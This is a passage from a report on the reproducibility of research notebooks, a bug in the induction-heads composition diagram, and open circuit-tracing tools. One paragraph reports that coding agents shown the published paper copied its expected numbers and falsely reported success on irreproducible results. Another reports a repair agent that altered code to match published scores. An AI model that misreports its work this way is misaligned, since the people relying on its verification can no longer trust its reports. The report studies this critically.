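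Jin and colleagues tested whether they could rebuild such environments. They took 12,106 Kaggle notebooks that had originally run successfully in under ten minutes, using only the competition's own data. In a current environment, 26% still achieved roughly their original score. The researchers then gave each notebook the library versions that were current when it was submitted, but the share fell to 12% because the rebuilt environments introduced new failures. Saving the environment at publication is therefore much more useful than recording the date and relying on someone to rebuild the environment later.

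### From 27,271 notebooks to 879

Samuel and Mietchen's study is the most useful for published research, because every notebook in it came from a repository mentioned in a biomedical article. Their program searched the archive PubMed Central, copied the repositories from GitHub, installed the required software and ran the notebooks from top to bottom. They ran the program in 2021 and again in 2023 on a larger collection.

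| Step | 2021 run | 2023 run |
|---|---|---|
| Notebooks found | 9,625 | 27,271 |
| Written in Python | 8,160 | 22,578 |
| Selected for an automatic run | 4,169 | 15,817 |
| Required software installed | 2,684 | 10,388 |
| Ran without error | 396 | 1,203 |
| Gave results identical to the original | 245 | 879 |
| Identical, as a share of those installed | 9.1% | 8.5% |
| Identical, as a share of all Python notebooks | 3.0% | 3.9% |

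The overall rate for 2023 is the product of the shares that got through each step:

$$0.70 \times 0.66 \times 0.116 \times 0.73 \approx 0.039$$

By far the largest loss came when the notebooks ran. Only 11.6% finished, even with all the declared software installed. According to the study's abstract, all 15,817 selected notebooks had declared dependencies, but according to its results, only 11,818 were in repositories with a dependency file. Notebooks without one ran in Anaconda, a standard bundle of scientific software, which may not have included what they needed.

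Samuel and Mietchen conclude that reproducibility is "low but improving", but their figures only partly support the claim of improvement. The share of all Python notebooks that gave identical results rose from 3.0% in 2021 to 3.9% in 2023, but that was because the program tried 70% of them in 2023, up from 51%. Among the notebooks it tried, the rate fell slightly, from 5.9% to 5.6%. The clearest improvement was among notebooks that ran to the end, 73% of which matched the original in 2023, up from 62% in 2021.

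Of the 324 notebooks that ran but gave different results, only one had a dependency file, compared with at least 353 of the 879 that gave identical results. Undeclared library versions are an obvious possible cause, since a notebook can run with the wrong version and produce a different number. Age may also contribute, because nearly all the notebooks with different results used Python 3.6 or older, while more than 90% of those with identical results used a later version.

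All these percentages are less precise than you would expect from so many notebooks. About three quarters of the notebooks came from repositories with ten or more, and a single faulty dependency list can break every notebook in a repository.

*A Large-scale Study about Quality and Reproducibility of Jupyter Notebooks* (2019), by Pimentel, Murta and colleagues, was far larger and drew on whatever notebooks were public on GitHub, including homework and abandoned experiments. They tried to run 863,878 Python notebooks, and 24% finished without an error, according to *CRABS* (2025). About 4% gave the same output as before, according to *Understanding experiments and research practices for reproducibility*.

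| Study | Notebooks tried | Ran without error | Gave the original result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pimentel and colleagues | 863,878 from GitHub | 24% | 4% |
| Samuel and Mietchen, 2023 run | 15,817 from biomedical papers | 7.6% | 5.6% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 42,546 popular ones from GitHub | 18.5% | Not tested |
| Jin and colleagues | 12,106 from Kaggle | 16% | 26%, within a tolerance |
| Kashiwa and colleagues | 19 from *Nature* papers, run by hand | 2 notebooks | 2 notebooks |

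The biomedical notebooks were much less likely to run than the general ones, but those that ran were far more likely to match the original output. The higher match rate is probably due partly to the method of comparison. Pimentel and colleagues compared outputs as strings of text, so a trivial difference could count as a mismatch, whereas Samuel and Mietchen used a tool designed for comparing notebooks.

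In the Kaggle study, more notebooks gave the right result than ran without error, because a notebook can save its predictions and then crash while drawing a chart. Jin and colleagues also counted a score as reproduced if a statistical test found no difference from the original, a standard that is easier to meet when the results are noisy.

For the *Nature* notebooks, two out of 19 is 11%, but the sample is so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 33%.

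None of these studies sampled interpretability notebooks, whose success rate could be higher or lower than those in the table. These notebooks often analyse public models whose weights anyone can download, which avoids the missing data that stopped Kashiwa and colleagues. But they also tend to rely on machine learning libraries that change quickly.

### Why a failed run says little about the finding

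A missing-module error means that the computer running the notebook lacked some software, which is no evidence about whether the original analysis was right. Samuel and Mietchen acknowledge that a person could easily fix many of the failures they found, but fixing thousands by hand was impractical. They also didn't use the Docker images (ready-made software environments) that some authors may have supplied, and they recorded only the first error in each notebook, so a missing module could hide a missing data file further down. This may be why missing data accounted for only about 14% of the errors in their automated study but was the main problem when Kashiwa and colleagues fixed problems by hand.

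The odds formula from the start of the report makes the point more exact. Suppose that 88% of notebooks behind true findings fail to run, and 94% of notebooks behind false ones. A failure then multiplies the odds that the finding is true by

$$\frac{0.88}{0.94} \approx 0.94$$

so odds of 3 to 1 fall only to about 2.8 to 1. A success would double the odds, since it happens to 12% of the true findings and 6% of the false ones. These percentages are invented, but the same thing happens whenever nearly everything fails: the failures tell the reader very little, and the rare successes tell more.

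Dong and colleagues used an AI agent to check 133 tables and figures in 36 papers accepted at the conference STAI-X 2026, and counted how many failures needed the authors' attention. Authors first filled in a form for each result, giving the command to run, the expected output, the running time and anything that would prevent an outsider from reproducing it. The agent failed to reproduce 85 of the results, but judged that 68 of those failures needed no action from the authors. For example, the data might be private, or the full experiment might take too long for a conference to run. Three of the 48 results that the agent did reproduce still needed a clarification or repair.

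Of the failures, 20% pointed to something the authors should fix, compared with 6% of the successes. After human review, 20 of the agent's complaints, covering ten papers, went to the authors. These complaints included missing code, crashes and differences between the code and the paper. The organisers eventually closed all 20, in some cases without a full reproduction.

Broken code is still a problem, because a reader who can't run an analysis has to rely on other evidence. If the data are permanently lost, nobody can check the result by re-running the analysis.

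### Repair by AI agents

Most of the rates above are for code that nobody tried to fix, or that somebody gave up on after an hour. AI coding agents have made fixing it much easier. On the hardest tier of CORE-Bench, a test in which agents rerun the code from published papers, the best agent scored 19% in 2024. Princeton's *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard now lists the benchmark as solved, after Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 did far better when run with the coding tool Claude Code.

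Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, gave two agents the original code and data from 54 papers, with 221 results to reproduce. Claude Code, using the later model Opus 4.6, got 93.4% right, and OpenAI's Codex got 62.1%. The materials often had missing packages and file paths that existed only on the author's computer, and Claude Code fixed these problems every time. The researchers had kept only results that came out identically when people ran the code three times, plus ten that nobody could reproduce because data or code were missing. The 93.4% therefore measures the agent's skill, not the share of social science that reproduces.

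Both agents recognised all ten impossible results when they had only the code and data. When they could also read the published paper, Claude Code's accuracy on these results fell to 63.3%. Over three runs of the ten tasks, it didn't report a failure in 11 of the 30 attempts where it should have. Alizadeh and colleagues found that the agents tended to take the expected number from the paper. Anyone who uses an agent to re-execute a study should therefore withhold the published results until the agent has finished.

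A repaired notebook may also no longer do what the original did. Jin and colleagues built an agent that reads the error messages, rewrites the code and tries again, at an average cost of 65 cents per notebook. It repaired 40.1% of 8,210 failed Kaggle notebooks with the model GPT-5.2 and 44.9% with the open model GPT-OSS-120b. When the researchers compared a sample of notebooks before and after repair, 71.5% of GPT-5.2's repairs did the same thing as the original code, compared with 52.7% of GPT-OSS-120b's. If the sample is representative, the agent faithfully repaired about 29% of the failed notebooks with GPT-5.2 and 24% with GPT-OSS-120b, so GPT-5.2 produced more faithful repairs despite fewer repairs overall.

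One type of repair in that system is unsuitable for verification. If a notebook runs but its score differs from the published one, the agent changes the code to bring the score closer. That is reasonable for an engineer who wants a working program, but it can't show a reader whether the published score was right, because the repair treats that score as correct. Nguyen and colleagues' repairs raise a similar problem, because they had a language model invent data to replace missing files. One notebook that had failed at its second cell ran all 24 after the repair, but with made-up customer data. The researchers say they wanted the code to run and did not expect it to reproduce any results.

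The biggest test so far took place in 2026, on papers accepted at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. Abid, in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, reports that 1,221 people used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers in 19 days. They fully reproduced 266 papers (12%), verified at least one claim in 51%, and found at least one claim they considered false or contested in 23%. Those last cases need careful handling because independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. Dong and colleagues mention that the organisers withdrew one accusation of error because the reproduction had compared running times in different units.

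Agents have therefore changed which failures matter. A missing package or a wrong file path used to stop most readers, but an agent can now often fix it in minutes. Agents cannot recover data that the authors never released, and readers still have to check any changes an agent makes.

### Distill's notebooks and OpenAI Microscope

Many of the notebooks that accompanied Distill's interpretability articles on vision networks use Lucid, a library for producing feature visualizations. Lucid was written for the first version of TensorFlow, Google's machine learning software, and the second version, released in 2019, dropped much of the old programming interface. These notebooks have the same problem as the one that numbered its classes from 1, on a larger scale. Somebody has to rewrite them for current software or rebuild the old environment, and the Kaggle experiment suggests that rebuilding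 often fails. Opening them in Colab doesn't help, because Google decides which software Colab provides. Distill has been on its indefinite break since 2021, so repairs depend on the authors or on volunteers.

OpenAI also built *Microscope* for the same research, a website with visualizations of every significant layer and neuron in eight vision networks. Its stated purpose was close to verification. Downes, in *OpenAI Microscope*, quotes the site's explanation that when someone makes a claim about neurons, "it's useful if others can quickly explore those neurons". Readers of the Circuits thread could use Microscope to inspect neurons that the thread had not discussed, but they could not use it to recompute anything.

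OpenAI also said the site's main value was in providing "persistent, shared artefacts" for long-term comparisons, as Analytics India Magazine reported. Finished images are more durable than code in one respect, because an image made in 2020 can be viewed without the software that produced it. But if a company closes the only site that hosts the images, every article that links to them loses that evidence. A public notebook is safer because anyone can keep a copy. Even when its code no longer runs, the copy still shows the saved text and output, much like a static paper.

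The best protection for both is a copy in an archive that the authors don't control. When Kashiwa and colleagues found the same code on GitHub and on Zenodo, a research archive, they used the Zenodo version because it has a permanent identifier and fixed contents.

### What a successful run proves

A successful re-execution shows that a particular version of the code, run on particular data in a particular software environment, produces the reported output within a stated tolerance. This rules out some errors, such as a number copied wrongly into a table or a figure from a different version of the analysis.

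How much a successful run rules out depends on where the computation starts. Dong and colleagues point out that a script can recreate a table by reading results the authors saved earlier, without repeating the experiment. For an induction head, the shortest check would redraw a chart from a saved list of scores, and it would succeed even if the authors had typed in those scores by hand. A longer check would load the model, feed it repeated random tokens and calculate the scores again. The longest would train the model from scratch. All three could produce the same chart, so a reader who sees only that "the notebook runs" can't tell which of them took place.

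Rerunning a paper's code never shows that the analysis was appropriate, and it repeats any bug in the code. *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning*, an article in the online AI magazine *The Gradient*, cites the computer scientist Chris Drummond for the view that running an author's code is desirable but not sufficient for good science. It adds that if nobody can get the result without the authors' code, the paper may not have captured what made the method work.

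Working code can still help readers find an error, because they can change it. Samuel and Mietchen mention an epidemiological paper whose authors also published a notebook. Other researchers used the notebook to reproduce the analysis, which ultimately led to the paper's retraction. This is a single case, but supporters of executable papers hope for this kind of outcome.

Supporters can also argue that code is worth publishing even if it will soon break, because it documents choices that a paper leaves out. This is a good argument for interpretability research. A paper may report that its authors ablated an attention head without saying whether they set its output to zero or to an average. It may also leave out which tokens they averaged over, or how they corrupted a prompt. Zhang and Nanda found that such choices can change the results of activation patching. Anyone replicating the work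 with new code can read these choices in the original script, even if it crashes on its first line. Broken notebooks can also be partly usable. In the group that Nguyen and colleagues considered hardest to repair, an average of 34% of the cells ran before the first error.

However, a saved notebook may not contain all the code that produced its output, as the tutorial with the missing softmax function shows. Notebooks also tend to record what the authors did without saying why. In the 19 that Kashiwa and colleagues read closely, fewer than one text cell in ten discussed the reasoning behind the analysis, and 29% of the notebooks in their whole collection had no text cells. A reader can learn from the code that the authors replaced a head's output with an average over 1,000 prompts, but may still have to ask them whether they tried replacing it with zero first.

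## A published error in a circuit diagram and which checks could catch it

Code can run without errors and still compute the wrong thing, as happened in the 2021 article in which Elhage and colleagues introduced induction heads. Readers can explore the article's attention patterns interactively, but a bug in the team's software made one of its diagrams wrong. The team later explained the bug in detail in a published correction, so we can work out which of the five checks would have exposed it.

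### What the diagram should have measured

The diagram was about how attention heads in the first layer of a small transformer feed into those in the second. Each head adds its output to a list of numbers the model keeps for each token, so a second-layer head can read what a first-layer head wrote. A head computes a query at the current token and compares it with a key at each token so far. Where the two match, it copies a third quantity, the value, from that token. The first head's output can affect the second head's queries (Q-composition), keys (K-composition) or values (V-composition). Induction heads depend on K-composition because their keys must include information about the preceding token, which a first-layer "previous-token head" writes at each position.

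A head's behaviour comes from four weight matrices, grids of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. The product *W*<sub>QK</sub> = *W*<sub>Q</sub><sup>T</sup>*W*<sub>K</sub> determines where the head attends, and *W*<sub>OV</sub> = *W*<sub>O</sub>*W*<sub>V</sub> determines what it copies. For K-composition between a first-layer head *h*<sub>1</sub> and a second-layer head *h*<sub>2</sub>, Elhage and colleagues defined the score

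$$C_K = \frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2}\, W_{OV}^{h_1}\rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2}\rVert_F\;\lVert W_{OV}^{h_1}\rVert_F}, \qquad \lVert M\rVert_F = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{i,j} M_{ij}^2}$$

The quantity on the right is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Dividing by the norms of the factors keeps the score between 0 and 1. *Formalizing composition*, an outside reader's analysis of this measure, rewrites the top of the fraction in a way that makes its meaning clearer. If *A* is the first head's matrix and *B* the second's, then

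$$\lVert BA\rVert_F^2 = \sum_{i,j} \sigma_{B,i}^2\,\sigma_{A,j}^2\,(v_{B,i}\cdot u_{A,j})^2$$

where the *u*<sub>A,j</sub> are the directions in which *A* writes, the *v*<sub>B,i</sub> are the directions from which *B* reads, and the σ's are their strengths. The norm is large when the second head reads strongly from the directions in which the first head writes strongly.

In the published diagram, the only first-layer head with significant links to the second layer was the previous-token head, which fed the induction heads through K-composition. Elhage and colleagues concluded that most heads in the model were not involved in substantial composition.

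### A shortcut that works for eigenvalues but not for norms

In a typical model from the article, the list for each token has 768 numbers, but a head works with only 64 at a time. *W*<sub>OV</sub> is therefore a 768 × 768 matrix *AB*, where *A* is 768 × 64 and *B* is 64 × 768. Multiplying them in the opposite order gives a 64 × 64 matrix, *BA*, which is far quicker to analyse. *AB* and *BA* always have the same trace (the sum of the entries on the diagonal) and the same nonzero eigenvalues (the factors by which a matrix stretches vectors whose direction it preserves), so the smaller matrix is enough to compute them. The team's linear-algebra library used this shortcut, but also applied it by mistake to the Frobenius norm, which depends on the order.

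Two small matrices are enough to show the problem:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\quad AB=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\quad BA=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

In a matrix product, the matrix on the right acts first. *B* keeps the first of two numbers and sets the second to 0, while *A* replaces the first number with the second and then sets the second to 0. In *AB*, the second number is already 0 when *A* moves it, so the product is zero and its norm is 0. *BA* has norm 1 because *A* moves the second number into first place, where *B* keeps it. Yet both products have trace 0, and 0 is their only eigenvalue.

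For K-composition, the library should have computed the norm of the first product below. It computed the norm of one of the other two:

$$\text{intended: } W_Q^{h_2 T} W_K^{h_2} W_O^{h_1} W_V^{h_1} \qquad \text{computed: } W_K^{h_2} W_O^{h_1} W_V^{h_1} W_Q^{h_2 T} \;\text{ or }\; W_V^{h_1} W_Q^{h_2 T} W_K^{h_2} W_O^{h_1}$$

Both wrong products put *W*<sub>V</sub> of the first head next to *W*<sub>Q</sub> of the second, which adds a requirement. For the norm to be large, the second head's keys must still read what the first head wrote, but its queries must also look for the kind of information the first head copied. A previous-token head and an induction head meet both conditions because the first copies a token's identity and the second searches for it. The faulty score therefore responded very strongly to induction and filtered out other kinds of composition.

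The bug was hard to notice because it produced a tidier diagram than the correct calculation did, and that diagram fitted the simplest account of induction. Meaningless links scattered across the diagram would have been more likely to make readers check it.

The shortcut could have given the right answer if the team had applied it to the squared norm, which is itself a trace:

$$\lVert AB\rVert_F^2 = \mathrm{Tr}(B^T A^T A B) = \mathrm{Tr}(A^T A\, B B^T)$$

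When *A* is 768 × 64 and *B* is 64 × 768, both *A*<sup>T</sup>*A* and *BB*<sup>T</sup> are only 64 × 64, so the correct calculation also takes little compute.

### What the correction changed

The bug affected only this diagram. In the corrected version, the link between the previous-token head and the induction heads is as important as before, but there is more composition elsewhere, mainly because two of the induction heads also draw on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. This makes the model look less unusual, since Elhage and colleagues had already mentioned that other two-layer models develop a head that looks further back, presumably so that induction heads can match longer sequences.

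The other evidence for induction heads did not depend on the faulty norm. The team used eigenvalues to test whether the heads match and copy tokens, and reordering is valid for eigenvalues. The evidence from the heads' behaviour on repeated random tokens did not involve the composition scores.

Redwood Research's results on a different two-layer model agree with the correction. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* reports that a hypothesis explained 62% of the induction heads' contribution to the model's predictions when it let the queries and keys use only the current and previous tokens, and 76% when it let them use the last three. The experiments don't use composition scores, so a similar bug could not have produced this result. But they can't confirm the corrected diagram, because the two models may have learned different circuits.

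Chris Olah discussed the bug in a 2023 online forum exchange about whether Redwood's results counted against the 2021 article. He wrote that his team had misunderstood the induction heads in its two-layer model because of a bug in a library he had written, and that a correction was planned. But he said the mistake did not reflect the team's general understanding of induction heads, since the team had chosen the model as the simplest example of composition it could find. Some evidence supports this. The article did describe more complicated induction heads, and when Redwood asked some of the researchers behind the 2022 follow-up how much of the effect the simplest account would recover, their guesses were roughly right. However, if the team relied on the faulty scores to decide which model was simplest, the bug may also have affected its choice of example.

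### The five checks applied to the diagram

| Check | What a reader could have tried | Would it have exposed the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Compare the diagram with its formula and with the attention viewer | No. The formula was right, and the viewer displays a different quantity |
| Re-execution | Run the authors' code with their library | No. It would have given the same wrong scores |
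| Variation | Disable first-layer heads one at a time and see whether the induction heads' attention changes | Probably, by revealing the missing link but not its cause |
| Replication | Compute the scores from the same weights with separately written code | Yes |
| Generalisation test | Compute the scores for other models | Not with the same library, and correct scores for other models would not have contradicted the diagram |

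The attention viewer shows how strongly each head attends to each token, multiplied by the size of the value vector at that token. This indicates how much information a head moves from one position to another, but not whether a head in the next layer uses it. A reader could have found a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens without being able to tell that two induction heads depended on it.

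The bug also affected the viewer slightly, because the default view gave less prominence to the head that the diagram had wrongly left out. Elhage and colleagues coloured the heads that the diagram linked through K-composition and recommended isolating them. They acknowledged that the colouring made the other heads harder to investigate, and linked to a more general interface.

Readers who focused on the mathematics would not have found the error either, because the bug was in the code, not the formula. *Formalizing composition* examines the measure closely and discusses a more precise way to scale it, which Nick Turner and Jack Strand proposed.

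The diagram even had a null baseline. By default, it subtracted the amount of composition expected between random matrices of the same shapes, which the team had estimated by experiment. If the team used the same library for this, the baseline contained the same mistake. Working out the baseline on paper would have been a better test. For random matrices whose entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected squared norm of a product is found by multiplying all the dimensions along the chain. For the top of the fraction in a typical model from the article, this gives

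$$\frac{\text{intended order}}{\text{reordered}} = \frac{768 \cdot 64 \cdot 768 \cdot 64 \cdot 768}{64 \cdot 768 \cdot 64 \cdot 768 \cdot 64} = 12$$

The library's squared norm for random matrices would have been about a twelfth of the correct value. The two-by-two example would have been an even simpler test of the software.

Elhage and colleagues did use an intervention to check one part of the diagram. They had ignored V-composition because its scores were low, but worried that many weak links might add up. They therefore ran the model several times with its attention patterns frozen, removing the contribution of composed heads, and found that this contribution made little difference to the model's predictions. Freezing the patterns excludes Q- and K-composition, which change where a head attends. The team said that the result had no bearing on these and that variants of the method could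 isolate them. A variant for K-composition might well have revealed the missing head.

Independent code would have been the most direct check. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.FactoredMatrix* documents a public tool for the same kind of matrices. The tool reverses the order of the factors to find eigenvalues, and the documentation includes a short proof that this is valid. The tool also calculates the Frobenius norm correctly, as the square root of the sum of the product's squared singular values. Running this code on the original weights would have produced scores that disagreed with the diagram. Neel Nanda, who created TransformerLens, also co-wrote the 2021 article, but a replication can be useful without a new team as long as the new code doesn't share the old code's mistake.

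### What outsiders had to work with

Elhage and colleagues released PySvelte, a library for making interactive figures from Python. They described Garcon, their software for examining the inside of large models, in a separate article. They did not announce a release of the linear-algebra library or the two-layer model's weights. They linked to lists of the largest entries in several models' expanded weight matrices, but those lists are not enough to compute a Frobenius norm, which depends on every entry.

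The decisive check was therefore practical only for people at Anthropic. Outsiders could train their own two-layer model, as Redwood did, but if they found extra composition, they could reasonably have attributed it to a difference between the models.

An executable paper that included the library and weights would have helped in this case, mainly by letting readers inspect and change the code, not by letting them rerun the calculation. Someone reading the source code might have noticed the invalid reordering, or replaced the norm function with a standard one and compared the results.

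### Two readings of the case

A notice directly above the original diagram warns that it contains an error and refers readers to a comment with the old and new versions. The comment gives the intended and actual calculations, so a reader can judge how much the mistake matters. Someone who has downloaded a PDF may never learn of a later correction. Any web page that can be updated has this advantage, even if its figures are static, so it isn't specific to interactive articles. The correction is also incomplete, because the text beside the original diagram still describes significant composition with only one first-layer head.

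Sceptics can point out that the error stayed in the article for more than a year, from December 2021 until at least Olah's forum comment. Nobody receives public credit for finding it. The acknowledgements do thank three people for finding broken links and typos in the article and its exercises, but anyone could see those mistakes without the model's weights.

This case shows that careful readers of an interactive article cannot always see its errors. One case isn't enough to estimate how often such errors occur, or whether they are more common in interactive articles than in PDFs. This bug would have been just as hard to see in a PDF with the same diagram. The authors disclosed it, but similar bugs may remain in articles whose authors never found or reported them.

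The correction says only that the team "became aware of a bug", and Olah's comment doesn't explain how the error was found either, so it isn't clear which check caught it. If an author found the bug while rereading the library, ordinary code review caught it. If someone's independent calculation disagreed with the diagram, replication did. If a reader noticed the overlooked head in the attention viewer and asked about it, the interactive format contributed more than the published record suggests.

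## Public tools for repeating circuit analyses on open models

Outsiders could not check the faulty diagram directly because they lacked the model's weights, and they cannot directly check Anthropic's articles about its commercial Claude models for the same reason. Since 2025, public software has let anyone apply Anthropic's newer method of circuit analysis to models with freely available weights, but readers still cannot repeat the original experiments.

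### How an attribution graph is made

An attribution graph is a diagram showing which features influenced which others, and which influenced the output, when a model processed one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the version discussed here. Its core calculation extends one from *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024).

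The first step is to train a sparse replacement for the model's MLP layers, called a transcoder. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder receives what goes into an MLP layer and predicts what comes out, using only a few active features at a time. Anthropic used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can also contribute to the outputs of later MLP layers:

$$\mathbf{a}^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,\mathbf{x}^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$$

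Here **x**<sup>ℓ</sup> is the input to layer ℓ, **a**<sup>ℓ</sup> is the activations of that layer's features, and **ŷ**<sup>ℓ</sup> is the predicted output. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Anthropic's largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, and about 235 are active on an average token. Its normalised error is about 22%.

If the transcoder completely replaces the MLP layers, it produces only a rough copy of the model. For a small 18-layer model, the best copy chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, which excluded the easiest predictions. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a corrected copy for each prompt. They add back whatever the transcoder missed as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret, and freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their original values. The corrected copy gives exactly the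 original output on that prompt, but it may use a different mechanism.

With those values frozen, the direct effect of one feature on another is linear, so a program can calculate it exactly. The effect of a source feature *s* on a target feature *t* is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where *a*<sub>s</sub> is the activation of the source and *w*<sub>s→t</sub> the strength of the connection. Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a connection of strength 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature. It then contributes 2, and if all the contributions to "say Austin" add up to 5, Texas supplied 40% of the total.

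Even a short prompt can produce millions of these connections, so the program prunes the graph. It takes the absolute values of the connections and scales those entering each node to add up to 1. If *N* is the resulting matrix, the total influence of each node on each other node, over paths of every length, is

$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \dots = (I - N)^{-1} - I$$

The program keeps the nodes and connections that most influence the output. With Anthropic's default settings, this typically removes 90% of the nodes and reduces the explained share of behaviour by about 20%. Researchers then label the remaining features, group them and test the resulting explanation by intervening on the original model.

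### Where human judgement enters

People choose the prompt, the size of the transcoder and the pruning threshold, but most of the judgement comes after pruning, when researchers label features by reading the texts that activate them. When Ameisen and colleagues studied addition, they could test each feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and they found many mistakes in their earlier labels. For example, they had labelled one feature as a general "sum ends in 5" feature when it actually responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. No such complete test exists for features about refusing a request or recognising a celebrity.

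The researchers then combined features with similar roles into "supernodes", such as one for everything related to Texas. They tried to automate this step, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. They did not measure how coherent the groups were and left readers to judge whether they made sense. Readers who open the features will find some odd members. For instance, the group for Michael Jordan includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan.

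The article's simplified diagrams show only the parts that the researchers found most noteworthy. They deliberately did not measure how much of the model's behaviour the diagrams explain, because the diagrams leave out necessary but "boring" parts. A diagram of six boxes may therefore omit a large part of the computation.

In their interventions, the researchers usually changed a whole supernode at once and checked whether other supernodes and the output moved in the expected direction. They typically tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect, which makes a positive result easier to get. Broader tests were fairly encouraging about short-range effects, with a rank correlation of 0.72 between the calculated influence of one feature on another and the measured effect of ablating the first. But predictions became much worse many layers after an intervention, so long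 chains of arrows deserve less trust than single arrows.

Some attribution graphs leave out the mechanism entirely. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", the graph for Haiku shows that the prediction "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to that token, because the method holds attention patterns fixed. Ameisen and colleagues admit that this could be considered a step backwards from their 2021 work on induction heads.

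### Browsing Haiku and tracing Gemma

Anthropic published nine case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, with interactive graphs, alongside *Circuit Tracing*. Readers can inspect the graphs by opening features and following connections, and they can object to a label or a grouping. They cannot carry out the other four checks (trying another prompt, restoring a pruned node, repeating an intervention and training a second transcoder) because each requires weights that Anthropic has not released.

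Anthropic released the circuit-tracer library for open models on 29 May 2025. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed it as participants in the company's fellowship programme, mentored by two researchers who had co-written *Circuit Tracing*. Decode Research added the library to its website, Neuronpedia, where visitors can type a prompt, get a graph, group its features and intervene on them without installing anything. Researchers can also upload graphs made with other software.

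Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) explain in *circuit-tracer* that a graph's web address records which features its author selected and how the author grouped them. A sceptical reader can therefore open the same circuit, move a doubtful feature out of its group and check whether the explanation still makes sense.

The researchers used the library to repeat one of Anthropic's best-known examples on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. The model completes "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in" with "Austin", with a probability of 44%. The graph contained a group of Texas features, which suggested that the model first identifies the state and then its capital. A similar prompt about Oakland produced a group of California features. The researchers then ran the Dallas prompt again with the Texas features set to −4 times their normal activation and the California features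 set to 10 times theirs. "Sacramento" became the most likely answer, at 30%, and "Austin" fell to 9%.

This is good evidence that the features influence which state's capital the model names. However, the intervention was very strong. The second most likely answer became "San", the start of several Californian city names, so part of the effect may have been a general push towards California.

Gemma 2 2B runs on the free version of Colab, but larger studies need much better hardware. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026), which studies planning in the Qwen-3 family of open models, recommends 3 terabytes of disk space and at least 40 gigabytes of GPU memory. A reader with a top-end GPU could rerun its experiments in about a day.

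### The joint account of August 2025

On 6 August 2025, Neuronpedia's Johnny Lin announced a joint article on circuit tracing in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*. In the joint article, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind report that several groups had written their own software for the method. EleutherAI had released a library called Attribute, and Goodfire had a private implementation. People had also generated more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia, though Lindsey and colleagues don't report how many tested a published claim.

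The replications reproduced many of the same kinds of findings as the original work. Their graphs generally made sense, though they had some uninterpretable parts and some gaps. Gemma 2 2B used the intermediate Texas step but also had shortcuts directly from Dallas to Austin. In Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, researchers found features that help it interpret unfinished sentences such as "Because the suspect changed the file". Intervening on these features changed how the model continued the sentence.

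Lindsey and colleagues were also frank about the limits:

- **One prompt at a time.** A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds any two numbers. To find a general method, researchers have to compare many graphs.
- **Error nodes.** In many cases, so much of the influence comes from error nodes that researchers cannot trace the important circuits.
- **Distorted geometry.** Other researchers found evidence that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. Attribution graphs of addition show something more like a lookup table, with features for specific combinations of digits. The transcoder may have broken up a smooth structure into separate pieces.
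- **Small models.** The behaviour that researchers found in small open models was often less "exciting" than in Haiku.

Sometimes nobody can tell whether a pattern comes from the model or the transcoder. To find a rhyme for "bent", models seemed to combine features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es" with features for the actual rhyme. The models may actually combine these features to choose a rhyme, or the transcoder may have split one feature into several.

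### Goodfire's test on a known circuit

Goodfire chose a task where researchers already had an answer to compare with. In 2023, Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". The end year has to be later than the start year. They found MLP neurons that together suppress earlier years and promote later ones.

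Goodfire trained its own cross-layer transcoder on 100 million tokens. The transcoder had 49,152 features in each of 12 layers, or 589,824 in total, and reached 59% token accuracy, which Goodfire considers consistent with Anthropic's results. The team wrote its own code to build and prune the graph, used Anthropic's software to display it, and skipped the grouping step.

They built the graph from the 1711 prompt alone. For each of the ten most likely answers, they took the 16 features with the strongest direct influence on it, which gave 160 before they removed duplicates. They then measured what these features promote for about a hundred starting years and picked the clearest and most interesting ones by hand.

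| Feature | Starting years for which it has an effect | What it promotes |
|---|---|---|
| 425104 | Nearly all | Large numbers, especially above 60 |
| 461858 | 6 to 14 | Numbers from about 10 to 30 |
| 349410 | Only 11 | Numbers around 11 |
| 402486 | Below 27 | Small numbers |
| 399423 | Odd years | Even numbers |

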